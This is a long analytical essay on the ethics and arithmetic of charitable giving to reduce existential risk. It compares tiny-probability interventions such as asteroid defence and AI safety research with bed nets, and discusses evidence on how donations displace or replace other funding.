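Alexander gave an example from ordinary charity. The careers group 80,000 Hours estimated that each year a typical doctor's work adds about 4 years of healthy life, while donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary adds about 300. Nobody knows the doctor's figure well, but even if it were fifty times too low, the donations would still do more good. Alexander found it very hard to find a believable figure that reversed the result.

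Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), think it would be reckless to put the risk of nuclear war this century below 1 per cent. Their reasons include the number of close calls within a single lifetime, leaders' selfish incentives for brinkmanship, and new technology that could upset deterrence. Readers can check and dispute these reasons. The 1 per cent figure is also well below their own estimate of about 3 per cent and the philosopher Toby Ord's 5 per cent, so it leaves some room for error.

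A commenter on the EA Forum was unconvinced by "if there's even a 1% chance" after seeing many estimates that were more than a hundred times off. If errors of that size are common, someone whose best guess is 10 per cent can't use 1 per cent as a floor, because that allows for only a tenfold error. They would have to defend a floor of 0.1 per cent or less. The 1 per cent for nuclear war is only a baseline risk, so a donor also needs a floor for the project probability.

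One way to test a speaker's sincerity is to ask whether she would do the same if the probability were a thousand times lower. If she would, her case never depended on the probability being at least 1 per cent. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Lewis warns against ignoring the probability in this way "so long as it is greater than 10^-lots".

Some people who worry about AI think even a 1 per cent chance is too low to justify much attention. One argued on Less Wrong that if sudden large gains in AI capability had only a 1 per cent chance in total, they would deserve little attention, because there are too many likelier emergencies. A reader replied that several independent 1 per cent chances of extinction soon add up; ten of them give a combined chance of nearly 10 per cent.

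### Matthews and Alexander on 10^-66

When Matthews criticised existential-risk giving in 2015, he used Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives. If giving $1,000 to MIRI cuts the risk from AI by 10^-17, it saves 10^35 lives in expectation. If it cuts the risk by 10^-66 (Alexander's reading of the other number Matthews gave, based on counting its zeroes), it saves far less than one. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell which number was closer to the truth.

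Alexander thought we could at least rule out a 10^-66 chance that a donation helps, since "nothing is ever 10^-66". He imagined an AI researcher who, in one particular second, is sucked up by a tornado (10^-12), hit by a meteorite (10^-16) and blown up by terrorists (10^-15). Meanwhile, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have faced each other in the presidential election (10^-4) and tied (10^-2), and the researcher has won the lottery twice running (10^-16). Multiplying these gives 10^-65, so anyone who puts a donation's chance of helping at 10^-66 is saying that it is ten times less likely than all of this happening together.

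That is an exaggeration, since Karnofsky's random number between 1 and 10^100 has a lower probability than that. Alexander has a stronger case for broad events that could happen in many ways, such as a research group doing something useful. But harm can cancel the benefit. If a gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and almost exactly the same chance of causing one, the net effect could be 10^-66, or zero, or negative. The tornado story makes it hard to believe that a donation has no chance of mattering, but Matthews can still doubt that it helps on balance.

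Alexander also pointed out that astronomers can predict the yearly chance of a giant asteroid impact quite precisely. It is far above 10^-66, so Matthews would face the same argument about asteroids whatever he thought of AI. But that argument works only if the payoff is enormous. At 10^-15 per dollar, the rate for the $1 billion asteroid programme, saving one expected life among people alive now costs $125,000. Someone who leaves out future generations can therefore accept the astronomers' figures and still choose to spend the money on bed nets.

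### Thorstad and the time of perils

A gift can save some of the 10^16 future lives only if those people come to exist, which is very unlikely if the risk stays high. To last another billion years on average, humanity would need a yearly risk of about one in a billion, a million times lower than a risk of 10 per cent per century. The reader who raised this problem with Brennan still agreed that a 10 per cent chance of extinction matters whatever one thinks about the far future, and objected only to the claim that tiny changes in the risk outweigh every other concern.

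Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often respond with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. According to the philosopher David Thorstad in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the hypothesis has to claim that the risk is about 10 to 20 per cent this century, drops by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays that low without exception for a million or a billion years. He finds this implausible at the outset and thinks its defenders have offered too little evidence for it.

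The gambit in his title is to reply, without much new evidence, that the hypothesis deserves at least some probability and that some is enough. He quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes establishes high stakes in expectation. If you are 99 per cent sure that the future holds only 10^11 more lives, and give a 1 per cent chance to 10^16, the expected number is about 10^14, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance.

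Thorstad objects that anyone can name scenarios with high stakes. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and would readily give it a probability below 10^-100. He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because countless claims compete and they can't all be true. So anyone who wants to give one of them a probability of 1 per cent has to justify that figure.

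In the comments, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability. He had been criticising a paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and counted this against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell is right that this doesn't follow, since a hypothesis that is probably false can still largely determine the expected value. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already knew this, and that he had left out his own probability because his arguments did not establish one.

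So they disagree mostly about the probability. Chappell thinks each side should offer arguments that might move the other, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting assumptions as the default. David Mathers, another commenter, argued that the time of perils is much more likely than the carols. People generally want humanity to survive and will try to make the world safer, and that motive could last for millions of years, whereas hardly anyone wants compulsory carols. This is the kind of argument Thorstad asks for, and it supports a fall in the risk, but it gives less reason to expect the risk to fall by a factor of 100,000 and never rise again.

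Thorstad also objects that the expected value of the future shrinks each time people use the gambit. Bostrom's 10^16 lives are 1.25 million times the number of people alive now. Suppose a donor answers three independent objections to counting those lives by saying each time that her view has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Together, these discounts divide the value of the future by a million, to only 1.25 times that of the present population. If she starts with 10^52 lives, it takes about 21 such discounts to reach the same value.

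The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad also quotes, argues that the expected number of future lives stays enormous even after steep discounts for uncertainty. He first gives Bostrom's 10^52 a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10^48 expected people, so cutting the risk by 10^-20 still creates 10^28 expected lives. He then suggests a one-in-a-trillion chance that the number of happy minds doubles with each fixed addition of energy, reaching figures like 2 to the power of a quadrillion. That number has about 300 trillion digits, so dividing it by a trillion removes only twelve of them. He also thinks that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite.

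Yudkowsky's complaint fully applies to this version, because no discount that evidence could justify would change its conclusion. The complaint doesn't apply to Chappell's 1 per cent if the people using that figure would drop the argument on learning that the chance was negligible.

### Counting only people alive now

A donor can avoid this whole dispute by leaving future generations out. In the $10 billion example, the programme has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the sum is:

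8,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 80 million expected lives

$10,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000 = $125 per life

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, put the cost of saving a life at $5,000, and at $4,500 in one passage, in a post for a series on giving in 2022. It used GiveWell's cost estimates for charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. The programme is forty times as cost-effective as the $5,000 benchmark. It would break even with nets if it cut the risk by 1 in 4,000, or by 1 in 3,600 at $4,500 a life. The break-even cut for a $10 billion programme is 1.25 divided by the charity's cost per life saved in dollars, so readers can update the result when GiveWell revises its estimates.

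At these odds, evidence can again change a donor's decision. If she started with the 1 in 100, the programme would be at least as good a choice as nets unless she was more than 97.5 per cent sure that it was worthless, so at 99 per cent she should buy nets.

A participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views made a similar calculation with a more pessimistic figure. Spending $10 billion to cut the chance of 10 billion deaths by 1 in 10,000 would save a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, which they judged worse value than the Against Malaria Foundation. They argued that even when the odds aren't very low, the case can depend on whether it is bad for people never to be born, one of the most disputed questions in ethics.

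The same method converts the published costs of reducing existential risk into a cost per present life saved. Thorstad quotes another such estimate from Greaves and MacAskill, who suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

| Estimate | Price of 0.01 points | Price per present life |
|---|---|---|
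| NunoSempere, AI safety research (median) | $27 million | $34 |
| Worked example | $100 million | $125 |
| Zhang, leaning against | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Break-even with nets | $4 billion | $5,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Cotra's last dollar | $20 billion | $25,000 |
| Asteroid defence, $1 billion programme | $100 billion | $125,000 |

The best-guess estimates put existential-risk giving ahead of bed nets even without counting benefits in the far future, but the deliberately cautious estimates do not. A donor who trusts the best guesses therefore doesn't need an enormous payoff to prefer existential-risk giving, while one who insists on a safe lower bound does. GiveWell's figure also has much better evidence behind it than any estimate above it in the table, so an adjustment like Karnofsky's would lower those estimates more.

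The table also favours existential-risk work in some other ways. It assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, though most people could survive some existential catastrophes. It also assumes that the catastrophe comes soon, though many of today's adults would already be dead if it came in 2100. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life instead of lives might cut the programme's advantage by about half.

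Giving What We Can concluded more confidently that donors who care about the long term should find options at least as good as $5,000 a life, and probably much better, but it counted long-term benefits as well. Its example of a charity that does well in both the near and the long term was the Clean Air Task Force, which works on climate change. Another charity adviser, Founders Pledge, had estimated that the Task Force saves a life for about $5,600. Giving What We Can suspected that this was too favourable for the near term alone, and relied on the long-term effects to bring the charity within the benchmark. It admitted that an estimate was hard to get for the fund it thought likely to be the best public option for reducing existential risk.

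### What a government should pay

A government faces a much lower bar than a donor, because it already pays far more than $5,000 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that the United States should do more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI even if future generations don't matter at all.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risks for the next hundred years from Ord's work: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. Since the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the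 next decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85 per cent. After allowing for people who die of something else first, this comes to about 1 per cent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Suppose a $10 billion programme protects about 340 million Americans, at a cost of $29 each. American regulators value a statistical life at $10 million, so the programme pays for itself if it lowers each person's risk of death by 3 in a million, or roughly 1 in 340,000, compared with the donor's 1 in 4,000. This calculation excludes everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born.

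Shulman and Thornley conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis supports governments spending much more than they do now on measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. As with a donor's spending, this depends on the measures working, but they could be far less effective and still be worth the money. They also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is plausible if the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction, since both policies would fund them.

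The paper's case against relying on the far future is political. An argument from 10^16 lives would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. Ord, whose estimates the paper uses, disagreed, replying that on many moral views it would be especially bad for one generation to wipe out humanity, whether because of the future it destroys or what earlier generations handed down.

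### What the far future adds

Leaving out the future also removes most of the difference between Parfit's two wars. A war that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive, so saving those 80 million from a war that would kill everyone is worth only about 1 per cent as much as preventing that war entirely. Refuges that would let a few survivors rebuild civilisation therefore look like a poor use of money. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods" and suggest that governments fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

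Counting only present lives also changes how a donor should compare dangers. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. His figure for nuclear war is low because he expects humanity to recover from most such wars. A donor who cares only about existential risk should therefore regard AI as a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. But a full-scale nuclear war is about half as likely as an AI catastrophe, so if either would kill 5 billion people, a donor who counts only present lives should regard AI as only twice as dangerous. She might well prefer to work on nuclear war if it offered cheaper opportunities.

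A donor can also count future people without believing in a vast future. If extinction risk stayed at 10 per cent per century, humanity could expect about nine more centuries after this one. At 8 billion people per century, that would add 72 billion lives and make the total ten times the present population. The cut in risk needed for the $10 billion programme to break even would then fall from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 40,000. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound would come to $1,250 a life and Cotra's last dollar to $2,500, both cheaper than nets. The $1 billion asteroid programme would still cost $12,500 a life.

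## Would the donor's money go to the better-odds work?

By the estimates so far, a dollar given to the $10 billion programme reduces existential risk about a thousand times as much as a dollar given to asteroid defence. As Yudkowsky conceded, this comparison doesn't help an asteroid charity's fundraiser if the donor loves telescopes and won't fund anything else. How much this weakens his objection depends on whether you are giving your own money or asking for someone else's.

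### Choosing and asking

A donor with $5,000 of her own and no restrictions on its use can always give it to the work with better odds, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to her in full. She would have a reason to choose asteroids if she doubted the programme's estimates, or if she wanted telescopes because they also protect cities. But if she says "I would never give to AI research", she is only predicting her own behaviour. That prediction is useful to a fundraiser, but it doesn't give her a reason to choose asteroids, because she is still free to fund AI research.

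Philosophers disagree about how far people should plan around their own failings. If the donor knows that she would soon cancel a monthly gift to a cause that bores her, but would give to asteroid defence for life, she might have a reason to choose asteroid defence, provided the two causes were roughly equally good. But if the programme does a thousand times as much good with the same money, one month's gift to it does as much as 83 years of the same monthly gift to asteroid defence.

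A participant in the 2013 thread made a similar point about Pascal's mugger. The mugger needs his victim to believe that enormous payoffs are possible and that they are more likely if she pays him than if she uses the money some other way. Ordinary evidence may never rule out the enormous payoffs, but it easily shows that paying a man who promises magic after forgetting his gun is a poor use of her money.

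A fundraiser or adviser can't move the donor's money himself. He has to ask what it would have done if he had never called. A request for c dollars is worth:

c × (rate of the work he asks for − rate of whatever the donor would have funded instead)

Suppose he asks for $5,000 for asteroid defence, at 10^-15 per dollar, and she agrees. The table compares three things she might otherwise have paid for. The last column uses the earlier prices per present life, which were $125,000 for asteroid defence, $5,000 for mosquito nets and $125 for the programme.

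| What the $5,000 would have bought | Change in the chance of preventing extinction | Change in expected lives, counting only people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| A holiday | Up by 1 in 200 billion | 0.04 gained |
| Mosquito nets | Up by 1 in 200 billion | 0.96 lost |
| A share of the $10 billion programme | Down by almost 1 in 200 million | About 40 lost |

If the donor would otherwise have spent the money on a holiday, the fundraiser is right to ask her for it, even though better work exists. He can justify asking without assuming an enormous future population, because $125,000 per life saved is far below the $10 million at which American regulators value a life.

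If the donor would otherwise have bought nets, the fundraiser's request still reduces existential risk, but about one fewer present life is saved. The exchange is worthwhile only if more than 200 billion lives would be lost to extinction. So a fundraiser who can interest a net buyer only in asteroids has to argue about the size of the future to win her over.

Usually he won't know what she would have done with the money. Suppose she might have funded the programme, and would otherwise have spent the money on herself. Then his request reduces existential risk only if the chance that she would have funded the programme is below 1 in 1,000. Above that, the expected loss to the programme is bigger than the gain to asteroid defence.

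He also has to decide which request to make. If he can make only one, and she is certain to agree to asteroid telescopes, he should still ask for the programme unless the chance of her agreeing to that is below 1 in 1,000. In practice he can often ask for the programme first and mention the telescopes if she refuses, as long as the first request doesn't end the conversation.

### What stops money from moving

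Donors' attachments are a common obstacle to redirecting their money. For example, Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied how Americans' giving changed after deadly tornadoes. People gave more when the tornado had struck their own state, and the effect was similar whether the study included places up to 200 or up to 500 miles from its path. Tornadoes in other states generally had no detectable effect on giving more than 20 miles away. Aid does as much good on either side of a state line, so the donors seem to have cared about helping their own state.

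Another possible explanation, the economists say, is that local news covered tornadoes in other states less. A fundraiser would want to know which explanation is right, because he can tell people about a disaster they missed but may not be able to make them care about one in another state.

Attachment to an organisation can be just as strong. One adviser to wealthy donors has observed that they often keep funding a failing charity, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake and letting down people they like. Donors usually lack the kind of prompt that a falling share price gives investors.

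Other money is restricted by rules that its owner has accepted. In Britain, people can pay money into an account with the Charities Aid Foundation and later tell the foundation which charities to send it to. They can't take the money out again, but they can send it to any registered charity.

Donors may also give for a particular purpose. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for work on the far future, decided to step back, they chose to close it. They believed that donors had trusted them to make sure the money served its intended purposes. The organisation that housed the fund has launched a separate one, mainly for AI work, and donors can decide whether to support it.

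Some donors' money can't legally go to election campaigns, even if electing different lawmakers would be the best way to reduce a risk. American tax law bars charities that receive deductible gifts from campaigning for or against candidates, so a foundation can't switch from funding research to funding a senator's campaign. An individual can, but federal law capped gifts to a candidate at $3,500 per election for 2025–26. Individuals can give without limit to groups that campaign independently of candidates.

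These rules may lead a foundation's lawyers to keep its research money out of politics, but they do not stop individual donors from treating politics and charity as alternatives. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024) compared gifts to the American Red Cross with federal records of political donations. In the six weeks after a foreign disaster, gifts to the Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent, while political donations fell by 18.8 per cent. They also compared places on either side of the boundaries between television markets, where neighbours see different political advertising, and estimated that, at average levels of giving, each extra dollar of political donations came with a fall of 33 cents in gifts to the Red Cross.

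Public money can be the hardest to redirect. American law lets an agency spend money only on the purposes Congress approved, and Congress voted $300 million for NASA's asteroid telescope in 2026. At 10^-15 per dollar, that sum reduces existential risk by about 1 in 3.3 million, compared with 1 in 3,300 if it went to the $10 billion programme. But NASA's managers cannot make that exchange. If they cancelled the telescope, Congress might pay for another space mission or borrow a little less, and AI safety researchers seem very unlikely to get the money.

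An astronomer who asks Congress for the telescope is therefore in the fundraiser's position, because the money he asks for would probably not have gone towards reducing existential risk otherwise. Congress is in the donor's position. A senator who thinks the AI programme is a thousand times better can propose paying for it, so she can't justify choosing the telescope by pointing out that it has its own line in the budget.

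### Do appeals take money from other causes?

Someone who raises money for a cause can rarely tell where that money would otherwise have gone, and economic theory doesn't settle the matter. *Are charities in competition?* explains that it depends on how far giving to one charity satisfies a person's desire to give to another. A donor who has just helped earthquake victims might feel that she has done her share, or she might feel more generous than before.

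Tornadoes can help answer this question because they strike unpredictably and hit small areas. Deryugina and Marx used American tax returns from 2002 to 2017, grouped into about 27,000 postal areas, and the paths of 327 fatal tornadoes. They looked at people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the path, who had not suffered losses themselves. Their combined donations to all charities rose by about $2.2 million per death. The standard error was $1.1 million, so the true figure could plausibly be from near zero to over $4 million.

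People's total giving rose, so they did not only move money from one charity to another. Charities near the tornadoes received about $740,000 more per death, and charities in the donors' own areas had no detectable losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Deryugina and Marx could rule out losses at those charities of more than 16 cents for each extra dollar. They could not detect losses at charities in other states, or tell whether one charity in the donors' area lost money while another gained.

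Annual tax data also can't show whether people give sooner and then cut back. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm could see this in *Lift and Shift* (2017) because they had daily records from the British charity accounts described above. The records cover 107,559 donors and gifts to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. During that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, a joint fundraising body for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

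In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to the committee and its members were almost five times their normal level. Over twenty weeks they averaged about 70 per cent above normal and never fell below it. Donations to all other charities rose by 10 per cent in the first five weeks and then fell below normal, and over the full twenty weeks the rise and fall cancelled out. Total giving was almost 7 per cent higher than usual. If the disaster charities had gained entirely at the expense of the others, the others would have lost about 4.5 per cent, and the data rule out a loss that large.

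In the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith, one of the economists, suggests that the other charities gained at first because an appeal reminds people to give to other causes too. The 2017 paper had argued against this explanation, since account holders who ignored the disaster appeals did not give more to anyone else. Perhaps the appeals reminded only those who were inclined to respond. Either way, a fundraiser who checked other charities' income after a month would have thought his appeal was helping them, when their donors were mostly just giving early.

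The average also obscures a fall of about 5 per cent in donations to health charities over the twenty weeks. Annual telethons, by contrast, increased donations to other charities with no later fall, although the economists tracked those effects for only about ten weeks.

The evidence that charities compete for donations is stronger when they do similar work. In November 2017, Adena and Hager randomly chose which of 7,686 German postal codes would see two weeks of Facebook videos asking for money for Save the Children (*Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, 2024). By the end of the year, the charity's income was about €18 per million inhabitants per day higher where people could see the videos, a gain of roughly 14 per cent.

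Adena and Hager also obtained data on online donations to 23 charities with similar aims. They estimate that these charities lost between €25 and €59 per million inhabitants per day, which is more than Save the Children gained. These estimates are very uncertain, and only the higher one is even weakly significant. On a German donation website, donations to children's projects fell relative to those for other projects while the videos ran, but the effect was no longer clear by the end of the year. I would not conclude that the campaign reduced giving overall, but these results make it hard to assume that an appeal for one children's charity doesn't reduce donations to the others.

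In *The Altruism Budget* (2019), Gee and Meer reviewed earlier research on whether people have a fixed amount to give and called it "decidedly mixed". They found little sign that people who give now give less later, but could not conclude the same about gifts to other charities at the same time. UniDistance's *Nonprice differentiation in charitable fundraising* describes newer experiments with the International Committee of the Red Cross, involving more than 300,000 potential donors. Letting people choose among several causes raised more money than asking for a single one, with no evidence of a loss in later campaigns.

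An existential-risk charity might therefore raise more by offering donors both AI research and asteroid defence. But each dollar that donors move from AI to asteroids cancels the benefit of about a thousand new dollars for asteroids, so offering both could easily do harm.

By the same arithmetic, the other studies are of limited use to an asteroid fundraiser. Suppose 16 per cent of the money he raises comes from other charities, in proportion to their usual income, and one charitable dollar in a thousand normally goes to work as good as the $10 billion programme. Then 0.016 per cent of his money comes from that work, well below the 0.1 per cent at which he would start to do harm. But if the losses fall mainly on similar causes, as the German results suggest, the share could be far higher. If even 1 per cent came from the programme, his appeal would do ten times as much damage as good, and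 none of these studies could detect an effect that small.

The German campaign also shows why the cost of asking matters. It raised €1.45 for every €1 spent, counting only donations up to the end of the year. If an organisation spent $1 on advertisements for asteroid defence and raised money at the same rate, it would reduce existential risk by 1.45 × 10^-15. By giving that dollar to the programme instead, it could reduce the risk by 10^-12, almost 700 times as much. Although the organisation can't redirect the donors' money, it can redirect its own advertising budget, so a request for tiny-odds work is easiest to defend when it costs almost nothing to make.

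### The few who fund existential-risk work

These studies mostly describe people who give modest amounts. Just over half of the British account holders are in the top tenth of the country's donors, but the typical one gave £450 a year. In Germany, the economists counted any postal code's daily donations above €1,000 as €1,000, so that a few big gifts wouldn't dominate the results. That is sensible when studying the public, but existential-risk work depends heavily on a few very large donors, and this method would count each of their gifts as at most €1,000.

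The tornado study comes closer to representing wealthy donors, because it covers only people who itemised their donations for tax purposes. They make up about 30 per cent of American households and account for an estimated 84 per cent of individual giving. But Deryugina told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the economists didn't have the data to separate income groups. An average over millions of households would in any case be weak evidence about a dozen foundations.

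Disasters also differ from existential risks in that television can show a flattened town, and the victims need help immediately. Fundraisers trying to prevent human extinction have to ask for help with something that has never happened. The telethons are a somewhat better comparison because they raise money for needs that continue from year to year, though they also have celebrities to attract donors.

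The available evidence suggests that large funders move money between causes more readily than the public does. A foundation that compares existential-risk work with global health, as Open Philanthropy did with Cotra's estimate, can respond to a better opportunity, while someone who gives out of loyalty to a local hospice will not. The foundation may also fix its existential-risk budget in advance, so that a grant for asteroid work would leave less for other existential risks.

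Many newer donors have most of their wealth in shares of one AI company, and rules about when they can sell may keep them from giving that money away for months or years. A persuasive asteroid charity might then receive this year's gift without changing what the donor gives over her lifetime. The British study lasted twenty weeks, which is too short to detect that kind of substitution.

So the case for asking donors to fund tiny-odds work is weakest with the people who pay for most existential-risk work. They can act on Yudkowsky's objection, and a fundraiser who steers them towards asteroids may well be taking money from something much better. This is less of a concern for a planetarium with a donation box by the exit, because most of its visitors weren't about to fund AI research, and some of the money would otherwise have gone on small purchases such as snacks.

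## What changes if another funder would have paid anyway?

Large foundations move money easily, which creates a problem for small donors. Suppose a foundation was going to cover an AI safety group's whole budget, and a donor gives the group $5,000. The foundation sees that the group needs $5,000 less from it and spends the difference elsewhere. This is replacement, the sense of "fungible" in which the grandmother who pays the rent really buys the parents a sofa. When it happens, the rate of the project the donor chose is a poor guide to what the donor's gift achieves.

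### What a replaced gift buys

Let r be the project's rate, f the share of the gift that is replaced, and r′ the rate of whatever the displaced funder buys instead. If she gives c dollars, the project gains only (1 − f) × c, and the other funder has f × c left to spend. The total reduction in risk is (1 − f) × c × r + f × c × r′. Dividing by c gives the effective rate of her gift:

effective rate = (1 − f) × r + f × r′

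If she doesn't know whether another funder would have covered the whole gift, f can stand for the probability that one would have. A 60 per cent chance means an f of 0.6.

Replacement can reverse the order of two projects. Suppose a middling-odds project has a rate of 10, in whatever units are convenient, and a foundation would have replaced nine-tenths of the gift. The foundation's next-best use of the money has a rate of 2. The gift achieves:

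(0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 2) = 1 + 1.8 = 2.8

A long shot with a rate of 3 that nobody else will fund achieves the full 3, so the donor should choose it, even though the other project looked more than three times as good. The two are equal when 10 − 8f = 3, or f = 0.875, and the long shot is better when f is higher.

The long shot wins only because its rate of 3 is higher than the foundation's next-best rate of 2. If its rate were 1.9, it would lose even with f at 1, because the fully replaced gift would still buy 2. Replacement can therefore overcome Yudkowsky's objection to a long shot only if the long shot is better than the next thing the large funder would buy.

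The $1 billion asteroid programme fails that test. Its rate was 10^-15 per dollar, against 10^-12 for the $10 billion middling-odds programme. Cotra's estimate of Open Philanthropy's last dollar, 5 × 10^-15, is a cautious guess at what a large funder does with money it gets back. Even if the foundation would have replaced all of a gift to the middling-odds programme, the gift would do five times as much as one to asteroid defence. Asteroid defence would come out ahead only if f were above 0.999 and the freed money did almost nothing for existential risk, perhaps because the foundation spent it on mosquito nets. A project as cost-effective as the old search for kilometre-sized asteroids, at 1.7 × 10^-14, does beat Cotra's last dollar, and would overtake the middling-odds programme once f passed about 0.988.

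An asteroid donor can't assume that her own f is zero either. Congress is already paying for NASA's telescope. If private donors covered part of the bill, Congress could cut its own contribution and put the money into another space mission. If half her gift replaced Congress's money in this way, her rate would fall to 5 × 10^-16.

A donor's choice between projects sometimes makes no difference. If one foundation will fully fund both the project with a rate of 10 and another with a rate of 3, a gift to either frees the same money for the same next-best use, so the donor achieves 2 either way. A Founders Pledge document on charities that raise money for other charities uses a model in which a community of funders agrees about how good every option is. In such a community, a donor who picks between two projects that everyone already plans to fund affects only who pays for which project.

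### GiveWell's percentages

GiveWell has published estimates of f for health charities. In its early years it counted every funder's costs alike. *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains why GiveWell began making explicit guesses about other funders for every charity it recommended. GiveWell thought the marginal programme of seasonal malaria drugs had about a 70 per cent chance of going unfunded without the Malaria Consortium, but the marginal bed-net distribution had only a 40 per cent chance of going unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation, because nets have more alternative funders. That makes f about 0.3 for the drugs and 0.6 for the nets.

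The resulting penalty for nets was only 20 per cent, because the displaced money would also have done some good. If the adjustment had included nothing else, this penalty would imply that the displaced money did about two-thirds as much good as the nets, since 0.4 + (0.6 × 2/3) = 0.8.

A gift can also draw money in, which GiveWell calls leverage. In its example, a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 handing them out, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. The charity's $5,000 therefore saves 750 lives, at $6.67 each. The formula gives the same answer if f is −1, since the gift brings in a dollar instead of pushing one out. The joint project saves 0.1 lives per dollar and the government's alternative saves 0.05:

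(2 × 0.1) − (1 × 0.05) = 0.15 lives per dollar, or 750 for $5,000

This doubled GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate for one deworming charity, where governments and drug companies covered about 60 per cent of programme costs.

More recent figures show how much f can vary for the same treatment. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* puts the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in to pay for the seasonal drugs at 20 per cent in the Nigerian state of Sokoto and 65 per cent in Togo. It estimates that money displaced from one of them, the Global Fund, does about 14 per cent as much good as the drugs. Using that figure for both funders and leaving governments out, a dollar keeps the following share of its face value:

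Sokoto: 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.14) = 0.83

Togo: 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.14) = 0.44

GiveWell estimated that, overall, funding in Sokoto was about 30 times as good as giving cash, and funding in Togo about 11 times as good. Differences in how much other funders would have paid anyway account for a factor of nearly two in that gap, and other differences between the places account for the rest.

When a reader asked whether any evidence supported the 20 and 65 per cent figures, a GiveWell staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally gone back to programmes it turned down to see whether somebody else paid, which seems the obvious way to check. But in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell gave itself 5 out of 10 for investigating its effects on other funders. It had commissioned a $197,000 external review but postponed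 most of the other work to deal with cuts in American aid.

Existential-risk donors have to make the same guess, but a few funders supply much of the money in their field, so a change in one foundation's plans can move f from nearly zero to nearly one.

### Does the freed money get spent?

Around 2022, effective altruists argued about whether small donations still mattered. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, but said small donors could still do a lot of good. Sceptics thought this too optimistic. They argued that a large foundation will fill the funding gap itself if it likes a project, and that if it has looked at a project and declined it, a donor with only an evening to research the question should wonder why.

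The usual reply is that a foundation with a fixed sum funds projects in order from best to worst, so a replaced gift lets it fund whatever came just below its old stopping point, which may still be very good. This is right if the foundation spends the money. But it may instead fund everything above a fixed standard and leave the rest in the bank. The gift then only adds to its balance, and r′ is zero until the foundation spends the money.

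Giving What We Can described a similar case in global health. GiveWell had carried $110 million over because Open Philanthropy had greatly increased its grants to the charities GiveWell recommended. If Open Philanthropy had been responding to how much those charities had already raised, gifts made to them in 2021 would have no effect until the carried-over money was spent. Giving What We Can still believed that a small gift to existential-risk work was more cost-effective than saving a life for $5,000, even after allowing for replacement. Its list of options included gifts to organisations that can't accept large donations, which Todd had recommended. f should be low for such gifts.

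A foundation may spend its saved money too late. In *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, Tristan Cook tries to estimate how much is lost if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can, arrives before a foundation has finished spending. He assumes that money has no charitable use after that. He also assumes that the foundation would have fully funded the small donor's project, that it funds only projects as good as this one, and that such projects turn up every year.

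On those assumptions, the only loss comes from the share of its capital that the foundation never spends. If the foundation spends 5 per cent of its starting capital each year and AGI arrives in eight years, it will have spent 40 per cent by then, so a dollar that replaces one of the foundation's own is worth 40 cents.

Cook applied this to Open Philanthropy's global health budget. He guessed that the foundation had historically spent 2 to 5 per cent of its assets a year. It had said that 8 to 10 per cent was best for this kind of work, and he gave it about a 20 per cent chance of reaching that rate. He estimated that a gift to GiveWell's top charities was worth about 55 per cent of its apparent value if there was an even chance of AGI by 2039, and about 35 per cent if there was an even chance by 2030. A commenter objected that the world might change slowly after AGI, leaving time to spend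 the remaining money. When Cook added that possibility, the result rose by about five percentage points.

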